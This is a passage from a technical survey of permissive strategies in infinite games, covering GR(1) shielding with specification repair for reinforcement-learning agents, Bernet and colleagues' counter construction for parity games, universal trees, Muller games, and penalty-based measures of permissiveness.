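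Another option is to assume that the plant makes progress by itself. Thistle's *On Control of Systems Modelled as Deterministic Rabin Automata* extends the theory to plants with such assumptions, for example that each of several machines running side by side keeps acting. The supervisor then only has to handle sequences that satisfy the assumption. Schmuck and colleagues give an example in which a plant can go from state *q* either to *r*, from which it can return, or to a goal state *s*. If we assume that the plant visits *s* infinitely often, the assumption already guarantees progress, so the largest supervisor exists and does not need to block the move to *r*. If we assume only that the plant visits *r* or *s* infinitely often, it could alternate between *q* and *r* forever, so the supervisor has to intervene.

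Jiao and colleagues give an example in which a requirement that appears only in the marked states can go unmet. A robot must keep inspecting zone 1 and stay out of zone 4, and the marked zones 0 and 3 have chargers. A supervisor built with the existing methods lets the robot inspect zone 1 forever without recharging. They therefore require every infinite sequence to visit marked states infinitely often. This makes charging a Büchi objective, and their test for whether a supervisor exists again depends on a minimum behaviour that the designer must supply.

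### The winning region as a shield

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the first answer to learning agents. They use *GR(1)* specifications, short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. Such a specification has initial conditions and rules for single steps, together with a progress requirement of the form

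(GF *a*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *a*ₘ) → (GF *g*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *g*ₙ),

where GF means "infinitely often". If every assumption *a*ᵢ about the environment keeps coming true, then every guarantee *g*ⱼ must keep coming true as well. Algorithms can solve these games in polynomial time, whereas synthesis for general temporal logic takes doubly exponential time.

The shield allows every action that obeys the step rules and keeps the game in the winning region, and it replaces any other. Georgescu and colleagues prove that, as long as the environment satisfies the assumptions, the agent always has an allowed action and the shield overrides only actions that would leave the winning region. They add that progress stays achievable from every state the agent visits but is "strictly not enforced", which is what "liveness-preserving" in the title means. They also write that the shield makes the whole execution respect the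 specification's guarantees, but this is true only of the step rules, not of the progress requirement.

Progress may not be achievable from some states in the winning region of a GR(1) game. A GR(1) specification also counts as satisfied when an assumption fails, so a state can be winning only because the agent can block an assumption there.

### Repairing the specification

A winning region is only as good as the assumptions behind it. Georgescu and colleagues therefore monitor the environment while the agent runs, and repair the specification when the environment breaks an assumption:

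1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they permit what the environment just did.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether the agent can still meet all the guarantees.
3. If it can't, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment could defeat the agent, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees.
4. The tool computes a new winning region, and the agent continues with the new shield.

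They tested this first on Minepump, a standard problem in which a pump must prevent a mine from flooding without igniting methane. The pump must run in the step after high water and stay off in the step after methane. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules. The repair keeps the methane rule and requires pumping only after high water without methane.

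The agents were deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn to estimate the value of each action. They trained for 200,000 steps in a simulation where the assumption held, and were then evaluated in one where it could fail. The rewards are negative because they represent costs, including electricity at a varying price. Success means obeying the repaired rules.

| Controller | Reward in evaluation | Success in evaluation |
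|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy, original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed strategy, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| DQN, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN, original shield, switched off when no action is allowed | −747 | 0% |
| DQN, shield repaired while running | −765 | 100% |

The two successful controllers followed the same rules, but the learning agent's costs were about a quarter lower. The fixed strategy allows only one action in each situation, while the shield also lets the agent pump early, for example when electricity is cheap. This is good evidence that a permissive shield is useful.

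The second test used *Seaquest*, where the submarine must not run out of oxygen and should eventually reach the depth of each diver who appears. Agents trained for 10 million steps with oxygen falling by one unit per step. In evaluation, oxygen fell twice as fast once it was down to 48 of 64 units. An agent with the original shield ran out of oxygen in every episode and scored 0. With the repaired shield, the agent never ran out and scored 59 on average, against 76 for an agent that had the correct shield from the start. Two methods that train agents to satisfy constraints without a shield also kept the oxygen above zero, but scored 20 and 22.

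The experiments did not measure whether the shield preserves progress in practice. In *Seaquest*, success covered only oxygen, because Georgescu and colleagues believe the shield cannot enforce the diver requirement. The repair also removed the requirement to keep rescuing divers at the two deepest of the four levels, since the submarine could no longer guarantee it. "Liveness-preserving" therefore applies only to the progress requirements that remain after the repair.

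For Minepump, they also tried a version that requires the pump to clear high water eventually. Methane could make this impossible by never going away, so they had to assume that two methane-free steps in a row keep occurring. No finite observation can refute this assumption, so the monitor can only warn after a long wait. The success figures do not cover this requirement either. The step rule already makes the pump run after high water whenever there is no methane, and two steps of pumping normally clear the water, so most of the progress in this example comes from a safety rule with an immediate deadline.

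### A robot that never charges

In the two-state example, both states belong to the winning region, so this shield never blocks anything and the robot can loop at *w* forever without charging. Looping forever also earns the most reward, a discounted return of 1/(1 − *γ*).

The shield becomes useful if we add a staircase that the robot can go down but not up. It blocks the edge to the staircase, because the robot could never reach its charger from the bottom. In *Seaquest*, an agent without a shield spent about a quarter of its training time in states from which it could no longer be sure of keeping its oxygen above zero. Preventing such irreversible mistakes is valuable, but a robot can also fail by putting off a reversible choice forever.

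Defenders of this answer can reply that making progress is the agent's job, not the shield's. The agent explores and pursues a reward, so it will make progress as long as the shield keeps progress possible.

Relying on reward works only if the best policy for the reward also achieves the goal. A designer could try to ensure this by giving the robot a bonus *B* each time it moves to the charger. Alternating between *w* and *c* then gives a return of *B*/(1 − *γ*²) from *w*, which exceeds the return from looping exactly when *B* > 1 + *γ*. The best policy never charges if the bonus is smaller than this, and charges at every opportunity without doing any work if it is larger. To get both work and charging, the designer would need a more elaborate reward, for example one that depends on the battery level, and would have to get it right without help from the shield.

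Relying on exploration works only if the agent never stops exploring. In some models, an agent that keeps choosing at random provably makes progress with probability 1. The DQN agents in the Minepump experiment chose a random action 5% of the time after the first fifth of training. If the two-state robot did the same and otherwise preferred to loop, it would leave for the charger with probability 2.5% at each step, or after 40 steps on average. But no fixed number of steps would guarantee that it leaves, and if the designer switched exploration off after training, the robot would never charge again.

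## Second answer: contain every memoryless winning strategy

A shield that only keeps the charger reachable lets the robot put off charging forever. Bernet and colleagues instead keep the guarantee that every play wins and accept less permissiveness. They call a winning strategy *permissive* if it allows every play that any memoryless winning strategy allows. It does not have to contain the winning strategies that use memory. In the two-state example, these include every *k*-loop strategy with *k* ≥ 1, because each needs a counter, and they are the reason no most permissive winning strategy exists.

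Memoryless strategies are a reasonable benchmark because they are enough to win a parity game. But a permissive strategy may need memory, as in the game with the hall, the laboratory and the depot. Bernet and colleagues prove that a few bounded counters provide enough memory for any parity game.

### Counting odd priorities

Under a memoryless winning strategy, a play visits each state of odd priority *p* at most once before it reaches a higher priority. If it visited such a state twice without reaching a higher priority in between, the two players could repeat the moves between the two visits forever, because the strategy allows the same moves each time the play returns to a state. The highest recurring priority would then be *p*, and the agent would lose. So if the game has *n*ₚ states of priority *p*, then *p* occurs at most *n*ₚ times between visits to higher priorities.

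The construction enforces a slightly looser version of this limit. It uses one counter for each odd priority *p*, with values from 0 to *n*ₚ, and all counters start at zero. Whenever the token leaves a state, the counters change according to the priority of that state:

- If the priority is even, the counters for all lower odd priorities go back to zero.
- If the priority is odd and its counter is below its bound, that counter goes up by one, and the counters for all lower odd priorities go back to zero.
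- If the priority is odd and its counter is already full, the increase carries over to the next higher odd priority that has room, and all counters below that one go back to zero. If no higher counter has room, the counters *overflow*.

The counters behave like the digits of an odometer, with the highest odd priority as the leading digit. In the original paper, the lowest odd priority is the leading digit because the lowest recurring priority determines the winner.

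Pairing every state of the game with every possible counter value gives a larger game in which the agent must avoid overflow. This is a safety game, so it has a largest winning strategy. That strategy is permissive when the agent plays it on the original graph with the counters as memory. It allows a move exactly when the agent can still avoid overflow afterwards, whatever the environment does.

To illustrate the carry, we add a laboratory of priority 3 to the two-state robot, with an edge from *w* to the laboratory and one back. The robot must now charge infinitely often and visit the laboratory only finitely often. One state has priority 1 and one has priority 3, so each counter is either 0 or 1. The table gives the laboratory counter first and the work counter second.

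| Counters on arrival at *w* | Counters after leaving *w* | Allowed moves from *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | Loop, charger or laboratory |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Loop or charger |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Charger only |

The robot never arrives at *w* with both counters at 1, because it could not leave again without an overflow.

Each visit to the charger resets the work counter to zero, so the robot can alternate between work and charging indefinitely. Once, in a round of its choice, it can instead visit the laboratory or loop at *w* once or twice. Either choice raises the laboratory counter to 1. No even priority is higher than 3, so that counter never resets, and from then on the robot can only alternate. Looping raises the laboratory counter because the full work counter carries into it, so the robot gives up its one visit to the laboratory for a longer stretch of work.

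The only memoryless winning strategy in this game always goes from *w* to the charger, so the construction allows more than the definition of "permissive" requires. But the extra loops have little to do with the task, since the robot gets them only because the graph happens to contain a laboratory.

### Why the strategy wins, and what it contains

Suppose a play avoids overflow but loses. Its highest recurring priority *p* is then odd, and from some moment on the play visits no higher priority. The counters for *p* and all higher odd priorities can be read as a single number. After that moment, every visit to *p* raises this number, and a visit to a lower priority either leaves it unchanged or raises it through a carry. Since the play visits *p* infinitely often and the number has a maximum, the counters eventually overflow, which contradicts the assumption. So every play that avoids overflow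 wins.

For the other half of the claim, the repetition argument shows that any play of a memoryless winning strategy visits priority *p* at most *n*ₚ times before it reaches a higher priority. Leaving a state of higher priority resets the counter for *p*, so the counters never carry or overflow. The memoryless strategy therefore also wins the safety game, and that game's largest winning strategy contains it. The same argument shows that the permissive strategy wins from every state in the winning region, because the agent has a memoryless winning strategy from each one.

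This half of the proof uses only the limit on repetitions. Neider and colleagues point out that the constructed strategy therefore contains every strategy, with or without memory, under which no odd priority *p* occurs more than *n*ₚ times without a higher priority in between.

The plays that avoid overflow form a closed subset of the winning plays, so a largest strategy exists for them. However, this subset leaves out some winning plays.

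Neider and colleagues generalise this method. The designer chooses a set of histories that a finite automaton can recognise, such that every play whose prefixes all belong to the set is winning. If the agent can also keep the play inside the set from every state of the winning region, the designer can solve a safety game instead of the original game. Neider and colleagues note that researchers who synthesise programs from temporal logic had already converted co-Büchi games to safety games. In the laboratory version of the two-state example, such a set could contain all histories with at most five visits to the laboratory. The method does not determine which set to choose, so the designer again has to pick a bound.

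### One counter value per state

The safety game can be much larger than the original game. If the original has 600 states, 100 for each of the priorities 1 to 6, the three counters have 101³ possible combinations of values, a little over a million, so the safety game has about 618 million states.

Instead of writing it down, the designer can describe the whole permissive strategy with one threshold per state. A lower counter value is never worse for the agent, because the counters then have at least as far to go before they overflow. Each state *v* therefore has a threshold *M*(*v*), the highest value with which the token can arrive there while the agent can still avoid overflow. When the token leaves a state, the shield computes the new counter value and allows a move to *v* if and only if that value is at most *M*(*v*). The game with 600 states needs 600 thresholds of three digits each.

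Bernet and colleagues compute the thresholds as follows:

1. Set every threshold to the highest possible counter value.
2. Look for a state whose threshold is too high. At an agent state, this means that a token arriving with that value would leave with a value above the threshold of every successor. At an environment state, one such successor is enough.
3. Lower the threshold to the highest value that avoids this. If even zero is too high, mark the state as losing.
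4. Repeat until no threshold is too high.

The two-state example has one counter, for priority 1, with bound 1. Both thresholds start at 1. A token that arrived at *w* with value 1 would overflow the counter on leaving, so *M*(*w*) drops to 0. Leaving *c* resets the counter to 0, which is within the threshold of *w*, so *M*(*c*) stays at 1 and the algorithm stops. If the graph had no edge from *w* to *c*, a token at *w* could only go back to *w*. A token that arrived with 0 would return with 1, above the threshold of 0, so the algorithm would mark *w* as losing.

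This is Jurdziński's 2000 algorithm for finding the winning region of a parity game. He described it in terms of *progress measures*, which label each state with a tuple of numbers. Subtracting each digit of *M*(*v*) from its bound gives such a label. The label is how much room the counters must still have when the token arrives at *v*, which is 1 for *w* and 0 for *c*. If the agent always moves to a successor with the lowest label, leaving a state of odd priority *p* lowers the part of the label that concerns *p* and higher priorities. Leaving a state of even priority *p* never raises the part that concerns priorities above *p*. *Solving First-Order Fixed-Point Logics via a Least-to-Greatest Transformation Based on Game Semantics* (2026) restates Jurdziński's result that if a graph has a progress measure, every infinite path in it satisfies the parity condition.

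So an algorithm for finding out who wins also yields a permissive strategy, without extra computation. For a game with *n* states and *d* priorities, Bernet and colleagues give a time bound of O(*n*^(*d*/2+1)) and a memory bound of O(*nd* log *n*). In 2002 these matched the best known bounds for computing the winning region alone. For a Büchi game, which has two priorities, the time is quadratic in the number of states.

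### The two-state robot gets no loops

In the two-state robot example, the thresholds are 0 for *w* and 1 for *c*. The robot arrives at *w* with the counter at 0 and leaves with it at 1. This exceeds the threshold of *w* but not of *c*, so the shield blocks the loop and sends the robot to the charger every time. The permissive strategy produced by the construction is therefore the 0-loop strategy, the least permissive of the *k*-loop strategies.

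The 0-loop strategy satisfies the definition because it is the only memoryless winning strategy in this game. Every other *k*-loop strategy is also permissive in this sense, since each contains the 0-loop strategy. The definition requires a strategy to allow only the plays of the memoryless winning strategies, and here there is just one such play from *w*. If the robot earns its reward by looping, as in the MDP version of the example, a shield that allows only this play leaves it with no reward.

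The designer can raise the bound on the counter. A bound of *b* lets the robot visit *w* up to *b* times in a row, which means *b* − 1 loops, so a bound of *k* + 1 gives the *k*-loop strategy. Bernet and colleagues mention doing this systematically by requiring the strategy to contain all winning strategies with at most *M* memory values, instead of only the memoryless ones. They leave out the details, but the repetition argument still works if we count pairs of a state and a memory value. There are *M* times as many pairs as states, so multiplying every bound by *M* is enough. For the two-state robot this gives the (*M* − 1)-loop strategy, so the designer still has to choose *M*, and no value is best.

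The standard bound also depends on how the designer draws the graph. Suppose the robot has three desks instead of one, each with priority 1, and from any desk it can stay, move to another desk, or go to the charger. The bound is now 3, so the robot can work for two steps between visits to the charger, even if it never changes desks. The specification and everything that matters about the task are the same as before, so the shield is more permissive only because the graph has more states.

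In other games the construction works as intended. In the game with the hall, the laboratory and the depot, suppose the laboratory has priority 3 and the other two states have priority 2. The single counter has a bound of 1 and never resets. The permissive strategy lets the robot visit the laboratory once, at any time, and then forbids only the edge from the hall to the laboratory. The robot can move freely between the hall and the depot before and after the visit. This strategy contains both maximal memoryless strategies and allows many plays that neither of them allows.

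Bernet and colleagues had temporary faults and later refinements in mind. In the hall, the robot can go to the depot if the laboratory door jams. The two-state robot has no such alternative. If something blocks the way to the charger for a minute, the shield allows only the blocked move, even though waiting at *w* for that minute would be harmless. The shield also rules out a later refinement in which the robot works for two steps before each charge. The usefulness of a permissive strategy therefore depends on how many memoryless winning strategies the game has, and a simple Büchi game with one route to the goal may have only one.

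### Muller games

In a Muller game, the winner depends on exactly which states recur forever, and an agent may be unable to win without memory. Memoryless strategies are therefore a poor benchmark for these games, and Neider and colleagues instead use strategies that keep certain scores low.

McNaughton introduced the scores while studying whether people could play Muller games as "casual living-room recreation". The score of a set of states counts how many times the play has visited the whole set since it last left it, so leaving the set resets the score to zero. In an infinite play, the set of states that recur forever is the only one whose score grows without limit and drops to zero only finitely often. The agent therefore wins if the scores of all losing sets stay bounded.

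McNaughton proved that in a game with *n* states, the winning player can keep the opponent's scores at or below *n*!, and later work lowered this bound to 2. Neider and colleagues call a winning strategy for a Muller game permissive if it contains every multi-strategy that keeps the scores of all losing sets at or below 2. In their safety game, the agent loses when the score of a losing set reaches 3. The largest winning strategy of this safety game yields a permissive strategy for the Muller game.

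They illustrate this with a game we can picture as a corridor between two rooms. The agent decides which room the robot enters from the corridor, and the environment decides how long the robot stays there. The agent wins if the robot keeps visiting both rooms or the environment keeps it in one room forever. The agent loses if the robot keeps returning to the corridor but from some point on enters only one of the rooms.

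The robot wins by alternating between the rooms. It could also visit the same room several times in a row before changing, and any fixed limit on these repetitions would be safe. But if the robot enters the same room twice in a row, the environment can bring the score of the set containing that room and the corridor to 3 by keeping the robot in the room for an extra step. So the constructed strategy lets the robot choose the first room freely and then forces it to alternate. Neider and colleagues note that a permissive strategy may allow more repetitions, as long as it eventually stops them.

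A Büchi game is also a Muller game, so both constructions apply to the two-state robot. In the Muller construction, the losing set is {*w*}, and its score is the number of visits to *w* since the last visit to *c*. A score of 2 is acceptable, so the robot may visit *w* twice in a row, which gives the 1-loop strategy. The parity construction gives the 0-loop strategy instead. Each strategy is permissive by its own construction's definition. They differ because the two proofs rely on different bounds, and neither bound reflects how often the robot should charge.

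The Muller construction also needs a much larger safety game, with up to (*n*!)³ states, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ for *n* = 10. A strategy that only has to win can save memory by rounding scores up and storing only the highest combinations. A permissive strategy can't do this, because a rounded score may block a move that the exact score would allow.

### How much memory a permissive strategy needs

Bernet and colleagues left open whether a smaller memory could replace their counters. The number of counter values is roughly the product of the bounds, so it grows exponentially with the number of priorities. They pointed out that if a memory polynomial in the sum of the bounds were enough, parity games could be solved in polynomial time, because a designer could build the safety game explicitly and solve it in linear time.

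They also restated the question in terms of automata. The counters form an automaton that reads the priorities of a play one by one and rejects the play if the counters overflow. It accepts every play that follows a memoryless winning strategy in any game of the given size, and it rejects every losing play. Researchers now call this a *separating automaton*, because it separates these two sets of plays. It may accept or reject the remaining winning plays. The question is how few states such an automaton can have.

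The counters have more values than necessary when there are many priorities. Their values form a tree, in which the leading digit selects a branch, the next digit selects a smaller branch, and each leaf is one complete value. A progress measure assigns each of the *n* states of the game to a leaf. The tree has large subtrees under every branch, but if many states are assigned to leaves under one branch, few states are left for the others. A *universal tree*, into which every tree of the same height with at most *n* leaves fits, can therefore be much smaller.

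The leaves of a universal tree can replace the counter values as memory. Every memoryless winning strategy has a progress measure that fits into the tree, so its plays never run out of leaves, and the largest strategy that avoids running out is again permissive. According to *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (2026), a game with *n* states and 2*k* priorities needs a universal tree with on the order of *n*^(log *k*) leaves, and an algorithm can solve the game in time proportional to the number of edges times the number of leaves. The counters can take about (*n*/*k*)^*k* values if the states are spread evenly over the odd priorities, so the tree reduces the exponent from *k* to about log *k* and makes the memory *quasi-polynomial* instead of exponential.

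A smaller memory does exist, which answers the question from 2002, but it cannot be polynomial. Czerwiński and colleagues proved in 2019 that every separating automaton contains a universal tree among its states, and that universal trees are at least quasi-polynomial in size. A polynomial-time algorithm for parity games would therefore have to work in some other way. Soleymani and Farina still described the known algorithms for parity games as quasi-polynomial in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (October 2026).

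For Büchi and co-Büchi games, universal trees give no smaller automaton than the single counter. These games have one odd priority, and if *n*ₚ states have that priority, the counter has *n*ₚ + 1 values, the fewest possible. A memoryless winning strategy may visit all *n*ₚ states in a row, and an automaton with fewer than *n*ₚ + 1 states would repeat one of its own states while reading these visits. It would then also accept a losing play that visits the odd priority forever without visiting a higher one.

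## Third answer: minimise the penalty for blocked moves

The permissive strategy of Bernet and colleagues allows the two-state robot no loops, and redrawing the graph can change the number of loops allowed without changing the task. Another approach lets the designer state how much each blocked move matters. Every edge out of an agent state has a weight, and a multi-strategy incurs this weight as a penalty each time it blocks the edge. The best winning multi-strategy has the lowest worst-case penalty. Any two penalties can be compared, even when neither of the two corresponding sets of plays contains the other. A lowest penalty can also exist in games that have no largest winning strategy.

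### Penalties for reaching a goal once

Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games*, introduced these penalties for reachability games. Whenever the token is at an agent state, the multi-strategy incurs the total weight of the edges that it blocks there. They consider three ways of combining these amounts along a play:

- **Summed:** add up all the amounts until the play reaches the goal.
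- **Discounted:** multiply an amount incurred after *t* moves by *λ*ᵗ, for a fixed *λ* between 0 and 1, and then add. Early blocks count for more than late ones.
- **Mean:** divide the sum by the number of states on the play.

The penalty of a multi-strategy is the worst value over all the plays that it allows.

One of their examples can be read as a delivery robot in a lobby. The robot can go to a corridor, a ramp or a waiting room, and the waiting room leads back to the lobby. The corridor and the ramp both lead to the goal. The corridor also has a door to the ramp, and the ramp also leads to a staircase, where the robot loses. The penalty is 6 for blocking the staircase, 2 for blocking the door from the corridor to the ramp, 5 for blocking the move from the lobby to the ramp, and 1 for blocking the move from the lobby to the waiting room.

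On the ramp, the multi-strategy has to block the staircase, for a penalty of 6. In the corridor, it can block the door to the ramp for a penalty of 2, or leave the door open and incur 6 if the robot goes through, so blocking is better. In the lobby, allowing only the corridor gives a total penalty of 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. Allowing both the corridor and the ramp gives at most 1 + 6 = 7, the lowest possible.

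A multi-strategy with a lower penalty does not always allow more. In the corridor, the multi-strategy with the lower penalty allows strictly fewer plays, because blocking a move with a small penalty avoids a larger one later. Two multi-strategies can also have the same penalty but differ in permissiveness. The summed penalty is still 7 whether the multi-strategy lets the robot visit the waiting room once or ten times before blocking it.

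To find the lowest penalty, Bouyer and colleagues turn the game into an ordinary one in which the agent picks a set of edges, incurs a penalty for each edge it leaves out, and lets the environment choose from the set. A state with *p* outgoing edges has 2ᵖ such sets, but the algorithm needs to check only *p* of them. It sorts the successors by the penalty still to come from each. If a set contains one successor, adding all those with lower future penalties avoids the penalty for blocking them without making the worst case worse. The best set therefore consists of the *k* successors with the lowest future penalties, for some *k* from 1 to *p*.

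The choice between summed, discounted and mean penalties affects whether a best multi-strategy exists. Suppose the two-state robot has to reach its charger only once, and blocking the loop carries a penalty of 1. In the worst play of the *k*-loop strategy, the robot makes all *k* loops and then the strategy blocks the loop once.

| Penalty | Penalty of the *k*-loop strategy | Best multi-strategy, in general | Complexity |
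|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 1 | Always exists if the agent can win, and can be memoryless | Polynomial time |
| Discounted | *λ*ᵏ | May not exist, or may need memory | NP ∩ coNP |
| Mean | 1/(*k* + 2) | May not exist, or may need memory | NP ∩ coNP |

A decision problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. The decision problem here is whether the agent can keep the penalty below a given threshold, or arbitrarily close to it.

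With summed penalties, every *k* is equally good, so the 0-loop strategy is already optimal. With the other two, a larger *k* always gives a lower penalty, which approaches 0 but never reaches it, because a multi-strategy with no penalty would have to let the robot loop forever.

The designer can still get arbitrarily close to the limit with two memoryless multi-strategies. One minimises the penalty without regard to the goal, and the other leads to the goal. The agent follows the first for *k* moves and then switches to the second. If the second has a penalty of at most *C*, the switch adds at most *λ*ᵏ*C* to the discounted penalty. For the robot, this means allowing everything for *k* moves and then blocking the loop, so the designer again has to choose *k*.

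### An optimum for parity games

In 2011, Bouyer and colleagues applied the mean penalty to parity games. A play that violates the parity objective has an infinite penalty. For any other play, the mean penalty is the long-run average penalty per move (formally the limit superior, since the average may not converge).

If the two-state robot has to charge infinitely often, the worst play of the *k*-loop strategy repeats a round of *k* + 2 moves: *k* loops, one forced move to the charger, and one move back. The strategy blocks one move in each round, so the mean penalty is 1/(*k* + 2). This is 1/2 for the 0-loop strategy and 1/12 for the 10-loop strategy, and no fixed *k* brings it to 0.

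A multi-strategy with growing delays does reach a mean penalty of 0. It lets the robot make at most one loop in the first round, two in the second, and *n* in the *n*th. In the worst play, it blocks the loop 42 times in the first 1,000 moves and about 1,400 times in the first million. The average penalty tends to 0, so no other multi-strategy has a lower mean penalty. The multi-strategy is also winning, because the robot still charges infinitely often.

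To show that an optimum exists in every parity game that the agent can win, Bouyer and colleagues translate the game into a *mean-payoff parity game*. In such a game, every move has a payoff, and the agent wants the highest long-run average payoff among plays that satisfy the parity objective. A play that violates the objective has payoff −∞. The translation works as follows:

1. At an agent state *q*, the agent picks a non-empty set *F* of edges to allow, and the token moves to a new environment state (*q*, *F*). The payoff of this move is −2 times the total weight of the blocked edges.
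2. The environment picks an edge from *F*, and the token follows it with payoff 0.
3. At an original environment state, the environment picks an edge as before, but the token passes through an extra state on the way, also with payoff 0. Every original move now takes two moves, which is why step 1 contains the factor 2.
4. All new states get the lowest priority in the game, so they never affect who wins.

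The best payoff the agent can guarantee is then the negative of the lowest mean penalty. For the *k*-loop strategy, a round of *k* + 2 moves becomes 2(*k* + 2) moves with a total payoff of −2, so the average is −1/(*k* + 2).

Bouyer and colleagues prove that the agent has an optimal strategy in every mean-payoff parity game. If the agent owns all states, this strategy proceeds in rounds. In round *i*, the agent visits a state with the even priority that will win the play, then spends *i* moves on the cycle with the best average payoff. Each visit takes a bounded number of moves, while the stretches between visits keep growing, so the visits don't affect the average in the limit. When the environment also has choices, the proof removes these choices one state at a time. Fixing the environment's edge at one state gives a smaller game for each edge, and the agent has an optimal strategy in each.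 In the full game, whenever the environment takes an edge from that state, the agent resumes the strategy for that edge where it last left off.

The growing rounds explain why the mean penalty always has an optimum in parity games but not in reachability games. A reachability play ends at the goal, so its one delay must be finite, and a longer one would have been better. In a Büchi play, which never ends, each delay can be longer than the last. Such growing delays generally require infinite memory, but co-Büchi games always have a memoryless optimum.

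No computer can store an unbounded counter, so a designer has to use a finite-memory strategy whose penalty is within some *ε* of the optimum. Such a strategy always exists. For the two-state robot, a *k*-loop strategy needs *k* = 98 to keep the mean penalty to at most 0.01, so choosing *ε* amounts to choosing *k*. Bouyer and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the lowest penalty, but they leave computing a near-optimal strategy to future work.

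### How hard the optimum is to compute

Deciding whether some winning multi-strategy has a mean penalty of at most *x* is in NP ∩ coNP, as is deciding who wins a parity game. A memoryless strategy for the environment in the translated game is enough to prove a "no" answer. With that strategy fixed, only the agent has choices left, and an algorithm can find the agent's best average payoff in polynomial time by searching for the best cycle in each suitable part of the graph.

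The translation above is too large for this proof, because it has a state for every set of edges. Bouyer and colleagues therefore use a second translation, in which the agent allows or blocks the edges one at a time. Whenever the agent allows an edge, the environment may take it as its candidate in place of the previous one. After the last edge, the token follows the current candidate. The environment does just as well deciding edge by edge, because it has an optimal strategy that fixes a ranking of the edges at each state and picks the highest-ranked edge that the agent allows.

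For a game with *n* states, *m* edges, *d* priorities and largest weight *W*, their algorithm takes time O(*n*^(*d*+3)·*m*·*W*). This is polynomial if the number of priorities is fixed and every weight is 1. For a Büchi game, the bound is *n*⁵·*m*·*W*. Solving the smaller translated game directly could take on the order of *n*¹⁶·*W* steps, so the algorithm works on the original graph and treats the sets of edges implicitly.

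### What the mean penalty can and cannot distinguish

The mean penalty can settle choices that the comparison of plays leaves open. The game with the hall, the laboratory and the depot has two maximal memoryless winning strategies, and neither contains the other. Suppose every edge has weight 1. If the strategy blocks the edge from the hall to the laboratory, the worst play alternates between the hall and the depot and meets a block on every second move, so the mean penalty is 1/2. If it blocks the edge from the depot to the hall, the robot ends up in the depot and meets a block on every move, so the mean penalty is 1. The designer would therefore block the edge to the laboratory. If visits to the laboratory matter more, the designer can give that edge a weight of 3. Blocking it then gives a mean penalty of 3/2, so the designer would block the edge from the depot to the hall instead.

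The mean is much less useful for deciding how long to delay progress. A multi-strategy that allows *n* loops in round *n* has mean penalty 0, and so does one that allows 2ⁿ. A multi-strategy that forces the robot to charge at every opportunity for the first million moves, and then starts to lengthen the delays, also has mean penalty 0. All three are optimal, although the robot would behave very differently under them over a week.

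Some ties of this kind are unavoidable if an optimum is to exist. In a parity game without a largest winning strategy, every winning multi-strategy has a strictly more permissive extension that also wins. If every such extension had a lower penalty, no multi-strategy could have the lowest penalty. Under the mean, an extension ties with the original when it allows extra moves only finitely often, or ever more rarely.

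In many Büchi games, having to keep visiting the goal therefore doesn't increase the optimal mean penalty. Suppose the agent can force its way from any state to the goal and back to any other state. It can then follow the best strategy for staying in the winning region, interrupt it ever more rarely to visit the goal, and have the same mean penalty as if it never went there. For the two-state robot, the optimal mean penalty is 0, the same as for a shield that never blocks anything. The optimal strategy still guarantees infinitely many visits to the charger, but with no limit on the time between them.

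In the co-Büchi version of the two-state game, where *c* is the laboratory, the mean is even less informative. Every winning multi-strategy must eventually block the edge to the laboratory permanently, since otherwise the robot could keep going back. From then on it incurs a penalty on every move, so if the edge has weight 1, every winning multi-strategy has mean penalty 1, whether it allows no visits to the laboratory or a thousand.

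### The case for discounted and summed penalties

A discounted penalty does distinguish these strategies, because a block on the tenth move adds more to the total than a block on the thousandth. A designer can justify the discount by taking *λ* as the probability that the robot's job continues for another move. Distant blocks then add little to the total because the job may end before they happen.

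For the two-state robot that must keep charging, the *k*-loop strategy has a discounted penalty of *λ*ᵏ/(1 − *λ*^(*k*+2)). With *λ* = 0.9, this is about 5.3 for *k* = 0 and 0.49 for *k* = 10. Each additional loop lowers the penalty, as expected of a measure of permissiveness. But the penalty approaches 0 without reaching it, so there is again no optimum.

Discounting also gives the distant future as little weight as the mean gives the near future. With *λ* = 0.9, a multi-strategy that allows everything for the first 50 moves and then blocks the loop every time has a discounted penalty of about 0.03, far lower than the 0.49 of the 10-loop strategy. But its mean penalty is 1/2, far higher than the 10-loop strategy's 1/12. The discounted penalty suits a robot with a short job, and the mean suits one that will run for years, provided the designer also limits the delays.

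Summed penalties are the best choice for a task that ends. Bouyer and colleagues showed in 2009 that there is always a memoryless optimal multi-strategy, computable in polynomial time. For recurring tasks, the sum is often useless. In the two-state game, the robot can meet a blocked move in every round, so every winning multi-strategy has an infinite sum.

### Games with chance

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) applies penalties to stochastic games, in which the agent, the environment and chance all affect the next state. The specification sets a bound on the probability of reaching a goal, or on an expected total reward, such as "the expected number of moves is at most 5". The paper covers only memoryless multi-strategies and leaves parity objectives to future work.

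There are two ways to combine penalties. A *static* penalty adds up the weights of the blocked actions over all states, counting each state once. A *dynamic* penalty is the worst-case expected sum of these weights along a play, so a block in a state that the agent rarely reaches adds little to the total.

A multi-strategy may also be *randomised*, drawing the set of allowed actions at random on each visit to a state. Suppose the agent has to choose once between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, the specification demands an expected reward of at least 0.5, and blocking the worthless action carries a penalty of 1. A deterministic multi-strategy has to block the worthless action, for a penalty of 1. A randomised one can block it with probability 0.5, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5 and reduces the expected penalty to 0.5.

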